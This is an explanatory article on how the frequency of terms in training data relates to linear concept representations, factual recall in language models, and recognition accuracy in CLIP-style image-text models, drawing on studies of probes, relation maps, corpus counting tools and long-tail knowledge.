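# How the frequency of terms in training data shapes linear concept representations

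## What is a linear representation, and how is exposure in training data counted?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict how a text continues. Its training data runs to trillions of words, mostly from the web, which covers subjects unevenly. For example, far more pages mention France and Paris together than mention the star Arcturus with its constellation, Boötes. Image-text models, which learn from captioned pictures, have similarly imbalanced data. Researchers have found that these networks represent some concepts in a simple form, as a straight direction or a single matrix in the space of numbers that the network computes with. Other concepts don't have this form, including some that the models have clearly learned. Researchers are now studying how much of this difference comes from the training data, and in particular from how often a term appeared in it. This matters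 in practice because many tools for reading or changing a model's internal state assume the simple form.

### From text to vectors

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. The network assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Meta's LLaMA-2 7B). A stack of layers then updates each token's vector in turn, using the vectors of earlier tokens. In "Miles Davis plays the", for example, the vector for "Davis" comes to carry information about one particular musician. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state.

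At the top of the stack the model turns the last hidden state into a prediction. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write λ(x) for that state, given the context x, and γ(y) for a fixed vector that the model stores for each possible next word y. The probability of y is then

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y)).

The exponent is the dot product of the two vectors, computed by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results, so the last step of the computation is linear apart from the exponential. The more closely a word's vector aligns with the hidden state, the more likely the word is. The layers before this step contain many non-linear operations, and their design doesn't guarantee that a human concept will lie along a straight line anywhere.

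### What "linear" can mean

In the oldest sense of the term, a linear representation is a direction in the space of word vectors. The vector for "queen" minus the vector for "king" is roughly parallel to "woman" minus "man". This single direction separates male from female words because a word's dot product with it is low for male words and high for female ones.

A probe is a simple classifier or regression, usually linear, that learns to read a property from hidden states. To train one for French, researchers collect many hidden states, label each one "French" or "English", and find a direction w and a constant b such that w·h + b is positive when the hidden state h is French. The probe also picks up whatever correlates with the label. Park and colleagues note that if French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could learn to detect that too. A steering vector, by contrast,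 changes the model's output. Adding it to the hidden states while the model runs moves the output towards a concept or behaviour, for instance from English into French.

Relations between things need more than a direction, because "capital of" has no two sides to separate; every country has its own answer. Here "linear" means that one matrix W and one offset b, the same for all pairs, take the subject's hidden state s to the state o that produces the object:

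o ≈ Ws + b.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied such maps, called linear relational embeddings (LREs), for about two dozen factual relations. If the relation "plays the instrument" is linear, the same map takes Miles Davis to "trumpet" and Cat Stevens to "guitar". The king-and-queen arithmetic is the special case in which W leaves its input unchanged, so the map only adds the offset.

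How these senses are related is less obvious than their shared name suggests. In a talk, *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Veitch (2023) called the linear representation hypothesis "widely believed folk wisdom" and described setting aside whether it was true to work out what it meant. Veitch's paper with Park and Choe proves a connection between probing and steering. A concept's direction among the output-word vectors γ acts as a probe, its direction among the context vectors λ acts as a steering vector, and the two coincide under a suitable way of measuring angles. The proof relies on the formula for P(y | x), so it covers only the last layer. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that experiments mostly find the clearest probes and the strongest steering in the middle layers. No such theorem applies there, so success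 with one method in those layers is weak evidence about another.

The hypothesis also comes in strengths. That networks represent *all* their features linearly is false: in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lie on a circle. That they represent *some* features linearly is close to irrefutable, since any counterexample can count as one of the others. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that there is "not one hypothesis but a family". Lee and colleagues would replace the slogan with a statement about a single case. Fix a model, a layer, a feature and a distribution of inputs. Write h(x) for the hidden state, y(x) for the correct value of the feature, and ℓ for a measure of error. The feature is linearly represented if some W and b exist with

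E[ ℓ( W h(x) + b, y(x) ) ] ≤ ε,

where E is the average over the inputs and ε a tolerance chosen beforehand. When y(x) is a label, this describes a probe; when it is the object's vector, it describes a relation map. The average runs over the whole distribution, and for rare concepts that clause has teeth: with thousands of dimensions to work in, some linear rule will fit almost any handful of examples.

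When a search for a linear representation fails, the researcher may only have tested for the wrong concept. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained probes on a network that had learned the board game Othello. Probes for "black stone" against "white stone" reached only 62–75% accuracy, which suggests a non-linear representation, but probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%.

### Four measures of exposure

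"Frequency" can also mean several things. Term frequency is how often a word or name occurs in the training data. A co-occurrence count is how often two terms appear in the same stretch of text, and it depends on whether that stretch is a window of a few words, a training sequence, or a whole document. A similar measure is the number of relevant documents, which *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) introduced for question answering. For the question of where Dante was born, it is the number of documents that mention both Dante and Florence, with each document counted once no matter how often it names them.

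Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures something else, namely how much more often two terms meet than chance would have them meet:

PMI(A, B) = ln [ P(A, B) / ( P(A) P(B) ) ].

In a million text windows, for example, A might occur in 1,000 and B in 500. If the two were independent, they would be expected to occur together in 1,000 × 500 / 1,000,000 = 0.5 windows. If they actually occur together in 100, that is 200 times as many, so the PMI is ln 200, or about 5.3. The table compares this pair with a much rarer pair and a much more common one.

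| Windows with A | Windows with B | Windows with both | Expected by chance | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 0.5 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.00005 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |

The pair that co-occurred once has the highest PMI, and the pair that co-occurred 5,000 times has no association. Anyone claiming that "frequency" produces linear structure therefore has to specify whether they mean how often terms co-occur or how strongly they are associated. PMI is also unstable when co-occurrence counts are low. The PMI of 9.9 comes from a single window, which might be a list or an accident, and without that window the value would drop to minus infinity.

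For factual questions, there is evidence that how often the question's entity and the answer's entity appear together matters more than how often either one appears. Kandpal and colleagues also counted the documents that mention the question's entity and, separately, those that mention the answer's. Both counts correlated with accuracy overall, but neither did among questions whose two entities appeared together fewer than five times.

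### Skewed counts and log scales

All of these counts are extremely uneven. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the hundredth most common word occurs about a hundredth as often as the most common one. In *InfiniSearch* (Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers, 2026), the search term "career" has millions of matches and "vicarious trauma" has 600. According to *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025), 99.7% of the entities in Wikipedia fall outside the most-mentioned group. Rarely mentioned items like these are called the long tail.

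Researchers plot counts on a logarithmic axis, where the step from 10 to 100 takes up as much room as the step from 100,000 to a million, because rare terms would be crowded together near zero on an ordinary axis. They often also average results within bins such as 1–10 and 10–100. A straight line on such a plot is a log-linear trend, meaning that performance rises by a constant amount each time the count is multiplied by a constant factor. If that factor is ten, each further gain of the same size requires ten times as much additional text as the one before. A log axis cannot show zero. Kandpal and colleagues drop questions with no relevant documents, reasoning that a zero probably comes from a linking error. This is sensible, but it also leaves out facts that were truly absent from the training data.

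### How researchers count

The simplest way to count exposure is to search the whole corpus. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, combined a fast counter with a search index and ran them over ten corpora totaling more than 35 terabytes. They found that about half the documents in two of those corpora, RedPajama and the caption collection LAION-2B-en, are duplicates, which matters for any count of exposure. If a model trains on the duplicates, they are real exposures, but a thousand copies of one page contain far less variety than a thousand different pages.

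*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) counts strings quickly with a suffix array, which sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that begins there. All occurrences of a phrase therefore sit in one block, and the length of that block is the count. The engine covers 5 trillion tokens and takes under 20 milliseconds on average to count a phrase in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. It also accepts AND/OR queries, which give co-occurrence counts. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) indexes raw bytes in compressed form instead of tokens. Ruckdeschel and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that, to their knowledge, infini-gram was the only publicly searchable index of a corpus on this scale, because older ones had gone offline or required users to host them.

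Exact matching misses paraphrases and spelling variants, which are common in language, so *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) uses softer matching. Exact matching also misses indirect mentions, such as "the team" when it refers to the Buffalo Bills. And it can count the wrong thing, because "Buffalo" may mean a city, an animal or a football team.

Entity linking addresses both problems by tying each mention to an identifier in a knowledge base. Kandpal and colleagues linked 2.1 terabytes of text this way, which took about three weeks on a 128-core machine. Gottesman and colleagues combined entity linking on Wikipedia with hyperlinks and a program that matches pronouns to what they refer to. As they retrieved more passages per entity, over 97% of the results stayed correct, compared with 84% for exact matching on the full name. Adding nicknames and ignoring capitals, a common way to catch more mentions,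 lowered the share of correct results from string search to 27%. But their corpus has only 3.6 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what a modern model is trained on, and ordinary web text lacks Wikipedia's dense hyperlinks.

A full-corpus index doesn't show which data a model had been trained on by the halfway point. To find this out, Merullo and colleagues searched the training batches of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI whose data is public and whose batches anyone can rebuild in order. They searched about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 terms, which took a day on 900 processors, and counted a co-occurrence whenever two terms appeared in the same training sequence. Their counts had a correlation of 0.99 with those from What's In My Big Data, an older tool. The older tool's counts were slightly higher because it counts co-occurrences across whole documents, which are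 often split up for training. Full-corpus counting takes less computation and seems good enough for work on finished models.

The training data of many commercial models is not public, so researchers use counts from an open corpus instead, as Kandpal and colleagues did for GPT-3. This practice has some support, because their rankings of questions by number of relevant documents were nearly the same across five corpora, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.97.

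### When two names stand in for a fact

Researchers count how often a fact's subject and object are mentioned together, such as "Paris" and "France" for the fact that Paris is the capital of France. No tool counts how often a corpus states the fact itself, because there are too many ways to phrase it. Both Kandpal and colleagues and Merullo and colleagues justify counting joint mentions by citing *T-REx*, in which Elsahar, Vougiouklis and colleagues matched sentences from the opening summaries of Wikipedia articles with facts from the knowledge base Wikidata and asked crowdworkers whether the text expressed each fact.

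The headline accuracy of 97.8% belongs to a method that assumes a paragraph stays on the article's main subject. The method closest to plain co-occurrence, which accepts any two linked entities in one sentence, scored 88%. Its accuracy varied by relation: 100% for membership of a sports team, 75% for spouses, 40% for "capital" and 14% for "shares border with". It fails when a sentence mentions two entities without stating the relation between them, as in "Jonathan Swift was born in Dublin, Ireland", where nothing identifies Dublin as the capital. The figures for single relations must rest on small samples, as the whole evaluation covered 2,600 matches. Still, country and capital, the standard example in this literature, is among the relations for which the proxy does worst.

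Web documents are longer and messier than encyclopedia summaries. When Kandpal and colleagues read 300 of the documents they had counted as relevant, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some pertinent information. Joint mentions are an even weaker sign of exposure outside factual relations. Merullo and colleagues doubt that joint mentions of "researching history" and "historian" capture how a model learns what a historian is.

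How much this matters depends on the comparison. If, for every country, 40% of joint mentions state the fact, the true counts are all smaller by the same factor, which shifts the curve sideways on a log axis without changing its shape. Comparisons *between* relations are affected more, because the share of joint mentions that state the fact may range from 14% to 100%, so the same co-occurrence threshold can correspond to very different numbers of statements. The count also doesn't distinguish between relations, so France and Paris get the same number whether the question is about the capital or the largest city.

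### Four questions that need separate answers

How accurately a model answers questions about a relation can differ from how linearly its hidden states encode that relation. OLMo-7B names the right constellation for 84% of stars when it first gets a few worked examples, but the relation's causality score is only 44%. This score is the share of cases in which using the LRE to edit the star's hidden state changes the answer to the intended constellation. The star-constellation pairs in that test appeared together about 21 times on average in the training set.

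Merullo and colleagues leave open whether common concepts are represented linearly more often or are just easier to detect with current methods. A probe for a rare concept may fail because it has too few training examples, even if the direction exists. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention.

Merullo and colleagues don't claim that frequency causes linear representations to form, because testing that would require retraining models on altered data. Lee and colleagues list the question as an open problem. France is mentioned more often than Arcturus, but it also has a short name, appears in far more kinds of text, and belongs to a small set of countries that writers constantly compare with one another. Any of these could help a network learn a single linear map from countries to capitals, and all of them correlate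 with frequency, which makes the cause hard to identify.

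## Do language models know facts better when their training text repeats them more often?

On average, language models answer a factual question more reliably when its subject and answer appeared together more often in their training text. But they learn some rare facts and miss some common ones. In the largest recent models, a fact's rarity seems to affect how easily the model can recall it more than whether the model learned it.

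### Counting the documents behind each answer

Kandpal and colleagues published the founding study in 2022. They asked models questions from the standard collections TriviaQA and Natural Questions, with no reference text to consult, and counted the training documents relevant to each question. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), got 25% of TriviaQA questions right when there were about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. The counts include many documents that don't help with the question. Such noise usually flattens a trend, so accuracy may rise more steeply with the number of helpful documents than these results show. Counts of one name alone predict accuracy less well, and Kandpal and colleagues think they predict it at all only because famous names appear alongside more other names.

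To check whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, the team measured human accuracy on Natural Questions by scoring each annotator against four others. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the reverse of the models' pattern. However, the annotators had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so their scores measure how hard the questions are to understand, not how hard the facts are to remember. In a more informative test, GPT-Neo models received a passage containing the answer, and they too did best on rare facts. They did worse on rare facts only when they had to answer from memory. The team also retrained a model without some of the relevant documents and saw accuracy fall, which suggests that the link between document count and accuracy is causal.

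Search helps because a model can then answer from a single page that states the fact, whereas it may need to have seen hundreds to answer from memory. When given three Wikipedia paragraphs from a keyword search, GPT-Neo models improved at every document count, and most on rare facts. Accuracy still depended somewhat on the count, because the search engine was slightly worse at finding passages for facts with few relevant documents.

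### Common numbers and popular names

Earlier that year, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) had found a similar effect in arithmetic, in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*. They asked GPT-J-6B to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers up to 50, after two worked examples. Its overall accuracy was 36%, but it scored 78 percentage points higher when the first number was among the most common tenth in the training data than when it was among the least common tenth. For addition, where overall accuracy was 88%, the gap was 17 points. Even the "rare" numbers appeared millions of times. If the model had learned the general rule for multiplication, its accuracy shouldn't depend on how common a number is. However, common numbers are often small or round, and therefore easier to multiply, which may account for part of the multiplication gap.

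A later test, *CoLoTa* (Toroghi, Guo and Sanner, 2025), used people instead of numbers. It took questions such as whether Barack Obama and François Mitterrand could have met while both were president, and replaced the famous names with those of obscure politicians. OpenAI's o1 and other models of its generation made more reasoning errors and invented more facts on the altered questions, although the logic was the same. The questions also require facts about the people, such as when they held office, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure comes from faulty reasoning.

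Counting documents takes a lot of computation and requires access to the training data. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) instead estimated exposure from the monthly Wikipedia page views of each question's subject. They tested ten models on PopQA, their set of 14,000 questions, many of them about obscure subjects. Accuracy rose with page views for almost every type of question. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, a 6-billion-parameter model scored 15% and the much larger GPT-3 scored only 19%, so greater size had mostly improved knowledge of popular subjects.

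Page views are useful in practice because a system can check them before it answers. With retrieved text, a GPT-Neo model of 2.7 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on the 4,000 obscure questions. For popular subjects, though, misleading passages sometimes caused GPT-3 to miss questions it could answer correctly without them. Mallen and colleagues therefore built a system that retrieves text only when the subject's popularity falls below a threshold.

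### The forecast of a quadrillion parameters

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to answer questions about rare facts accurately from memory. They plotted the accuracy of the BLOOM models on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents against the logarithm of model size, and fitted a straight line (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit). Extending the line to the accuracy of people, or of a strong system trained for the task, gave more than 10¹⁸ (a quintillion) parameters. Their introduction gives 10¹⁵ (a quadrillion) as an example of the size needed for competitive accuracy. The BLOOM models span about two and a half powers of ten, and the quintillion estimate extends the line by almost seven more, so the good fit over the measured range is little evidence that the estimate is accurate.

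The largest open models of 2026 have about 1.6 trillion parameters, nine times as many as BLOOM-176B. On a log scale, that is about a seventh of the way from BLOOM to a quintillion parameters. If the trend had held, these models would still be poor at rare facts.

For the facts in Wikipedia, Kandpal's forecast now looks much too pessimistic. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia articles. They gave each model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears, and checked whether it could supply the missing name or date. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 supplied 95–98% of the facts. Among the fifth of facts from the least-visited pages, Gemini 3 Pro still supplied 94.5%. These scores may overstate what the models know, because a hundred or so words of context may help a model to guess, although the team tried to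 exclude guessable facts. Newer models also train on far more text than BLOOM did, so a fact that once had 50 relevant documents may now have many more. Kandpal's forecast did not account for this growth, because it held the training data fixed and varied only the model's size.

The earlier pattern still holds for more obscure facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity and tested 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of model size (R² = 0.91). After accounting for size, release date made no measurable difference, although small models have improved quickly on reasoning tests. Li argues that better methods can make up for smaller size in reasoning, but a fact such as a founding date is either stored or not. Even the largest model couldn't reliably name both the subfield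 and one real work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations. The fit with size is partly due to how the questions were selected, because Li dropped any that a stronger reference model missed and a weaker one answered correctly.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put size and exposure into one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored how real and relevant the references were, from 0 to 1. For 16 models from four families, the best fit was

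quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19).

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Near the bottom of the curve, a model invents references from a template. In the middle, quality rises steadily with the logarithms of P and S, and near the top it levels off. The two coefficients imply that multiplying the parameters by ten improves quality as much as multiplying the topic's publications by roughly 1,600. The formula explains 60% of the variation, with 42% from model size and another 18% from the topic. S only approximates training exposure, and a topic with more publications also has more facts to learn, so the topic's coefficient probably understates the effect of repetition.

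Larger models also tended to recall less-cited papers, a result that doesn't depend on comparing topics. Among the real papers that each model recalled, the median citation count was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the version with 405 billion.

The largest model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million publications, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that raising the second score to 0.90 would take about 50 trillion parameters. The gap between these two topics is larger than is typical for this model. Across all 24 topics, its scores had almost no correlation with the number of publications (0.02, against a median of 0.55 for all 38 models), because most of its references were correct whatever the topic.

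### Stored, but hard to reach

The newest models are still less accurate about rare subjects in ordinary use. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), which measured factual accuracy in longer passages, GPT-5 scored 0.74–0.88 on popular subjects and 0.50–0.63 on rare ones. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 mainly omitted more facts when entities were obscure. It recalled 39% of the reference facts about popular entities and 24% of those about obscure ones, while the share of its statements that were correct fell only from 79% to 76%. Llama 4 Scout recalled less than a tenth of the facts at every level of popularity, so its recall had little room to vary with popularity.

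These gaps are surprising if the models have stored nearly everything in Wikipedia. Calderon and colleagues explain them by separating storage from recall. They count a fact as recalled only if the model answers four plain questions about it, two in each direction (for example, which band first played at the Boardwalk club, and where Oasis first played). Between the most-visited and least-visited fifths of pages, Gemini 3 Pro's storage differed by 5 points. Among the facts it had stored, recall differed by 21 points (85% against 63%). When the model could reason at length before answering, the gap in recall shrank to about 12 points. The questions require no chain of deductions, so Calderon and colleagues think the reasoning text helps the model find a fact it has already stored.

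Smaller models probably lack more of the facts altogether. The 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 failed to reproduce 85% of the facts, and the 27-billion-parameter version failed to reproduce 23%. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined PopQA questions that Mistral-7B and Qwen-8B answered wrongly with high confidence. The correct answer typically ranked 42nd in Mistral's list of possible next tokens and 16th in Qwen's. For about a third of these questions, it wasn't in Mistral's top hundred. A low rank doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact, since another prompt might still bring it out. For the same reason, a wrong answer about a rare fact is weak evidence that the model's hidden states lack it, which matters for any attempt to link frequency to representation.

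### Models with a complete record of their reading

Most of the studies so far estimate exposure from proxies or from documents that mention two names. Gottesman and colleagues trained their own models, of up to 1 billion parameters, on Wikipedia text with every entity labeled, so they know the training step at which each pair of entities appeared. The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer tracked accuracy better than page views or the count for either entity alone.

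During training, the models gained the most overall on frequent facts. Yet between checkpoints, the largest model learned about 8% of the facts that had appeared only 1 to 10 times and forgot about 5% of those that had appeared more than 1,000 times. These exceptions may partly reflect how the passages were worded. Among facts with over 1,000 appearances, the ones the model got right had a larger share of passages that named both entities, instead of using a pronoun or a description such as "the 47th president". Timing may also contribute, because the model learned most in the last stretch of training.

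Repetition also makes a fact harder to override. Gottesman and colleagues gave the model false statements, such as "The capital of France is Rome," and then had it complete a sentence about the same fact. The model gave the false answer less often when the subject and the true answer had appeared together frequently in the training data.

In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) compared eight models of four designs, all trained on the same Wikipedia text, and counted the sentences that mention both halves of a fact. The models had to pick the right answer from a list. They scored 26–33% on facts with fewer than 1,024 such sentences and 79–89% on more frequent facts. According to the curve the researchers fitted to the results, each time the number of sentences grows tenfold, the error rate falls by about 18% in the least efficient model and 24% in the most efficient.

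The two studies disagree about which facts models learn better as they get larger. Gottesman and colleagues found that larger models did better on facts with at least 100 joint mentions and hardly any better on rarer ones. Christoph and colleagues found the opposite when they moved from a LLaMA-style model of 208 million parameters to one of 360 million. Accuracy rose from 29% to 33% on the less frequent facts and fell from 89% to 85% on the most frequent.

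The studies conflict partly because they define frequency differently. A fact with 500 mentions counts as frequent in one and infrequent in the other. They also use different tests, and picking an answer from a list requires less knowledge than producing it unaided. An S-shaped curve like the one Smith and colleagues fitted would account for both results. Larger models improve most on facts in the steep middle of the curve, and little on those still at the bottom or already near the top. This could also explain why Kandpal and colleagues saw larger models improve on questions about rare facts while Mallen and colleagues saw almost no improvement.

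### Adding facts to a finished model

Developers often update a model by training it further on new documents. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) did this to OLMo models with about 9,000 recently revised Wikipedia articles related to 100 people and places. The articles were newer versions of ones in OLMo's original training data. They counted a person or place as learned when the model scored at least 60% on ten questions about it. Models repeatedly learned and then forgot those that had been common in the original data, and seldom learned the rare ones. Mousavi and colleagues call prior frequency the strongest predictor of whether a model acquires new knowledge.

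The average scores suggest only that an entity's prior frequency predicts a model's score after an update better than it predicts the size of the gain. At OLMo's best checkpoint, scores had risen from 33% to 42% for rare entities and from 49% to 56% for common ones. The rare entities improved at least as much but started further from the 60% threshold. Giving OLMo the right article at the time of the question produced higher scores, 61% for rare entities and 64% for common ones.

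### When a count is a poor guide

A model can answer some questions without remembering the specific fact. Mallen and colleagues found high accuracy on questions about which country something is in, and no link between accuracy and popularity. The name often indicates the country. When a question has few possible answers, such as an object's color, a model can often answer correctly by giving the most common one. A model can also follow a rule. In the arithmetic study, GPT-J converted decades into years almost perfectly, with little difference between common and rare numbers, because the answer only requires adding a zero.

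Models can also fail to recall facts for reasons that have little to do with how often those facts appear. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes rarity as necessary but not sufficient for knowledge to count as long-tail. For example, tokenizers break unusual names into many fragments, and later training that rewards cautious answers can keep a model from stating a fact it has learned.

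*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts in 12 languages and found a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's count and its probability of being recalled. This correlation describes the overall trend, and predicting whether the model will recall a single fact is much harder. For each language, the paper identified the cut-off count that best separated recalled facts from missed ones. In English, the cut-off was 108 documents, which sorted 82% of the facts correctly. But OLMo recalls about 80% of the English facts, so predicting that it recalls every one would be nearly as accurate.

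In other languages, the cut-off ranged from 12 documents in Spanish to 3,485 in Arabic, and the model recalled hundreds of facts that fell below it. In Catalan it recalled 384 such facts, compared with 7 in English. Liu and colleagues attribute most of these to transfer, meaning that the model learned the fact from English text and could use it in Catalan. Many involve relations with few possible answers, such as continents and religions, so lucky guesses probably contribute. The hidden states provide better evidence of transfer. Over the course of training, a prompt's hidden states came to be closer to those of its English translation for rare facts the model got right than for rare facts it got wrong. Counting documents in only one language can therefore miss most of the text from which the model learned a fact.

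## Does concept frequency predict how well image-text models recognise and draw things?

Models trained on captioned images, much like language models recalling facts, are more accurate on average at recognizing things that appeared more often in their training data. Each tenfold increase in a thing's count has been associated with a gain of about 6 to 10 percentage points. Image generators show a similar trend. But the count explains only part of the difference in accuracy. A model trained on a large collection can recognize things that are rare in its data better than a model trained on a small collection recognizes common ones. The few studies that have examined the vectors inside these models suggest that linear structure depends more on the variety of examples than on their number.

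### How CLIP matches images with captions

Most of this research concerns CLIP, a design that OpenAI introduced in 2021. CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns a caption into a vector of the same length. During training it receives a batch of captioned images and computes the dot product of every image with every caption. Training raises the scores of the true pairs relative to the mismatched ones. For an image xᵢ with caption tᵢ, the quantity to minimize is

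−ln [ exp(φ(xᵢ)ᵀψ(tᵢ)/T) / Σⱼ exp(φ(xᵢ)ᵀψ(tⱼ)/T) ],

where φ is the image network, ψ is the text network, and T sets how much small differences in score matter. The sum runs over all the captions in the batch. A second term does the same for each caption, with the sum running over the images.

To classify a new photo, a researcher writes one caption for each candidate class, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and picks the class whose caption vector has the highest dot product with the image's vector. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labeled examples for the task. In effect, each caption vector is a linear probe for the image vectors. CLIP's accuracy on a concept therefore depends on whether the image vectors separate that concept along some direction and whether the text network places the concept's name in that direction. Accuracy alone doesn't show which of the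 two failed when CLIP gets a photo wrong.

### Counting 4,029 concepts

*No “Zero-Shot” Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) is the main study of frequency in these models. The researchers gathered 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets: 17 for classification, 2 for retrieval (matching images and captions) and 8 for image generation. The concepts include objects such as "goldfish", places such as "alley" and activities such as "brushing teeth". The researchers then counted how often each concept appeared in five training collections, from CC-3M, with about 3 million captioned images, to LAION-400M, with 400 million.

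For the captions, they reduced each word to its dictionary form and searched for every word of the concept's name. For the images, they gave a tagging model called RAM++ a short description of each concept and accepted a tag only if the model's probability reached 0.7. This strict threshold avoids false matches but misses some true ones. The final count included only pairs in which both the caption and the image contained the concept, because many captions don't describe their image. In LAION-400M, 5% of the pairs had no concept in common between caption and image. In YFCC-15M, whose captions come from users of the photo site Flickr, 36% had none. When the researchers checked 200 pairs from each collection by eye, they judged 7% of the LAION-400M pairs and 40.5% of the YFCC-15M pairs mismatched.

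They then compared the counts with the performance of ten CLIP models and found a log-linear trend in both classification and retrieval. The trend held for different architectures and prompt wordings, and whether the counts came from captions, images or both. The table shows the average classification accuracy of one architecture, ViT-B/16, after training on four of the collections.

| Training data | No matched pairs | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
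|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 4% | 12% | 17% | 27% | 39% |
| CC-12M | 16% | 26% | 32% | 46% | 57% |
| YFCC-15M | 21% | 25% | 30% | 39% | 46% |
| LAION-400M | 52% | 52% | 57% | 61% | 71% |

Under a log-linear trend, steady improvement requires exponentially more data. Suppose a model recognizes a concept 40% of the time after 100 examples and gains 10 percentage points with each tenfold increase in examples. Reaching 70% then takes 100,000 examples, a thousand times as many. The models trained on CC-3M and CC-12M improved at close to this rate. The one trained on LAION-400M gained only about 6 points per tenfold increase, and at that rate a 30-point gain would take about 70,000 times as many examples.

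The trend isn't perfectly straight. In the three smaller collections, accuracy rose less from 1–10 pairs to 10–100 than at either of the later steps. For CC-3M and CC-12M, accuracy also dipped for some concepts with more than 10,000 pairs. Udandarao and colleagues suggest this is because many very common words are ambiguous ("watch", "bear", "fly") or broad. A word like "dog" covers such varied images that accuracy depends heavily on which ones are in the test.

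### Are rare things just harder to recognize?

Common concepts might score well only because the training data contains near-copies of the test images. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues studied a model trained on 200 million images minus the 50 million most similar to the test photos in ImageNet, a standard collection of photos in 1,000 classes. The model's accuracy fell substantially, but the log-linear trend remained. However, the filter used only ImageNet, so near-copies of images from the other test sets may have stayed in. The trend also appeared in a model trained on 30 million computer-generated images and captions with a deliberately different mix of concepts.

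Neither control addresses the possibility that rare things are harder to recognize. Many of the rarest concepts are bird species or aircraft models that look almost alike, and a Cassin's finch might be difficult to identify even after thousands of examples. Comparing training collections doesn't fully solve this, because the same concepts tend to be rare in all of them (correlations between their concept counts ranged from 0.63 to 0.97). The published trends also average over groups of concepts with similar counts, which hides how much individual concepts differ.

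The same doubt applies to "Let It Wag!", a test that Udandarao and colleagues built from 290 of the rarest concepts in LAION-400M. Half of them had fewer than 100 matched pairs. The team collected 130,000 new photos and tested 40 CLIP models. A ViT-B/16 model trained on LAION-400M scored 67% on ImageNet and 39% on the new test. Stronger models had smaller gaps, and the best scored 83% on ImageNet and 72% on the new test. Rarity probably explains some of the gap, but the new test also requires finer visual distinctions than much of ImageNet does.

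Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) give better evidence in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*. They asked ChatGPT for synonyms of each concept, searched LAION's captions for all of them, and used another language model to discard captions with the wrong meaning, such as those about tiger sharks or Tiger Woods when the concept was the tiger. Accuracy again rose with frequency. CLIP averaged 60–80% on ImageNet but scored below 10% on some rare classes, including the night snake.

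They then replaced each name in the prompts with its most common synonym. For example, they used "ATM" instead of "cash machine" because it is about ten times as common in LAION. This improved accuracy, and across nine test sets it worked better than prompts that people had carefully written. The photos and the image network stayed the same, so visual difficulty can't explain the improvement. Common names may also be less ambiguous than rare ones, which could explain part of it. Still, CLIP had evidently learned what some of these things look like without connecting them well to their rarer names. Large language models similarly have trouble retrieving rare facts that they have stored.

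### Does "no zero-shot" follow?

In conference slides about their paper, Udandarao and colleagues explain that "zero-shot" used to describe tests on classes that were absent from the training data. Web collections are so large that researchers no longer knew what was in them, and the phrase came to mean only that a model had received no examples for the task. They conclude that CLIP's results are not zero-shot in the older sense, because most of the test concepts appear in its training data.

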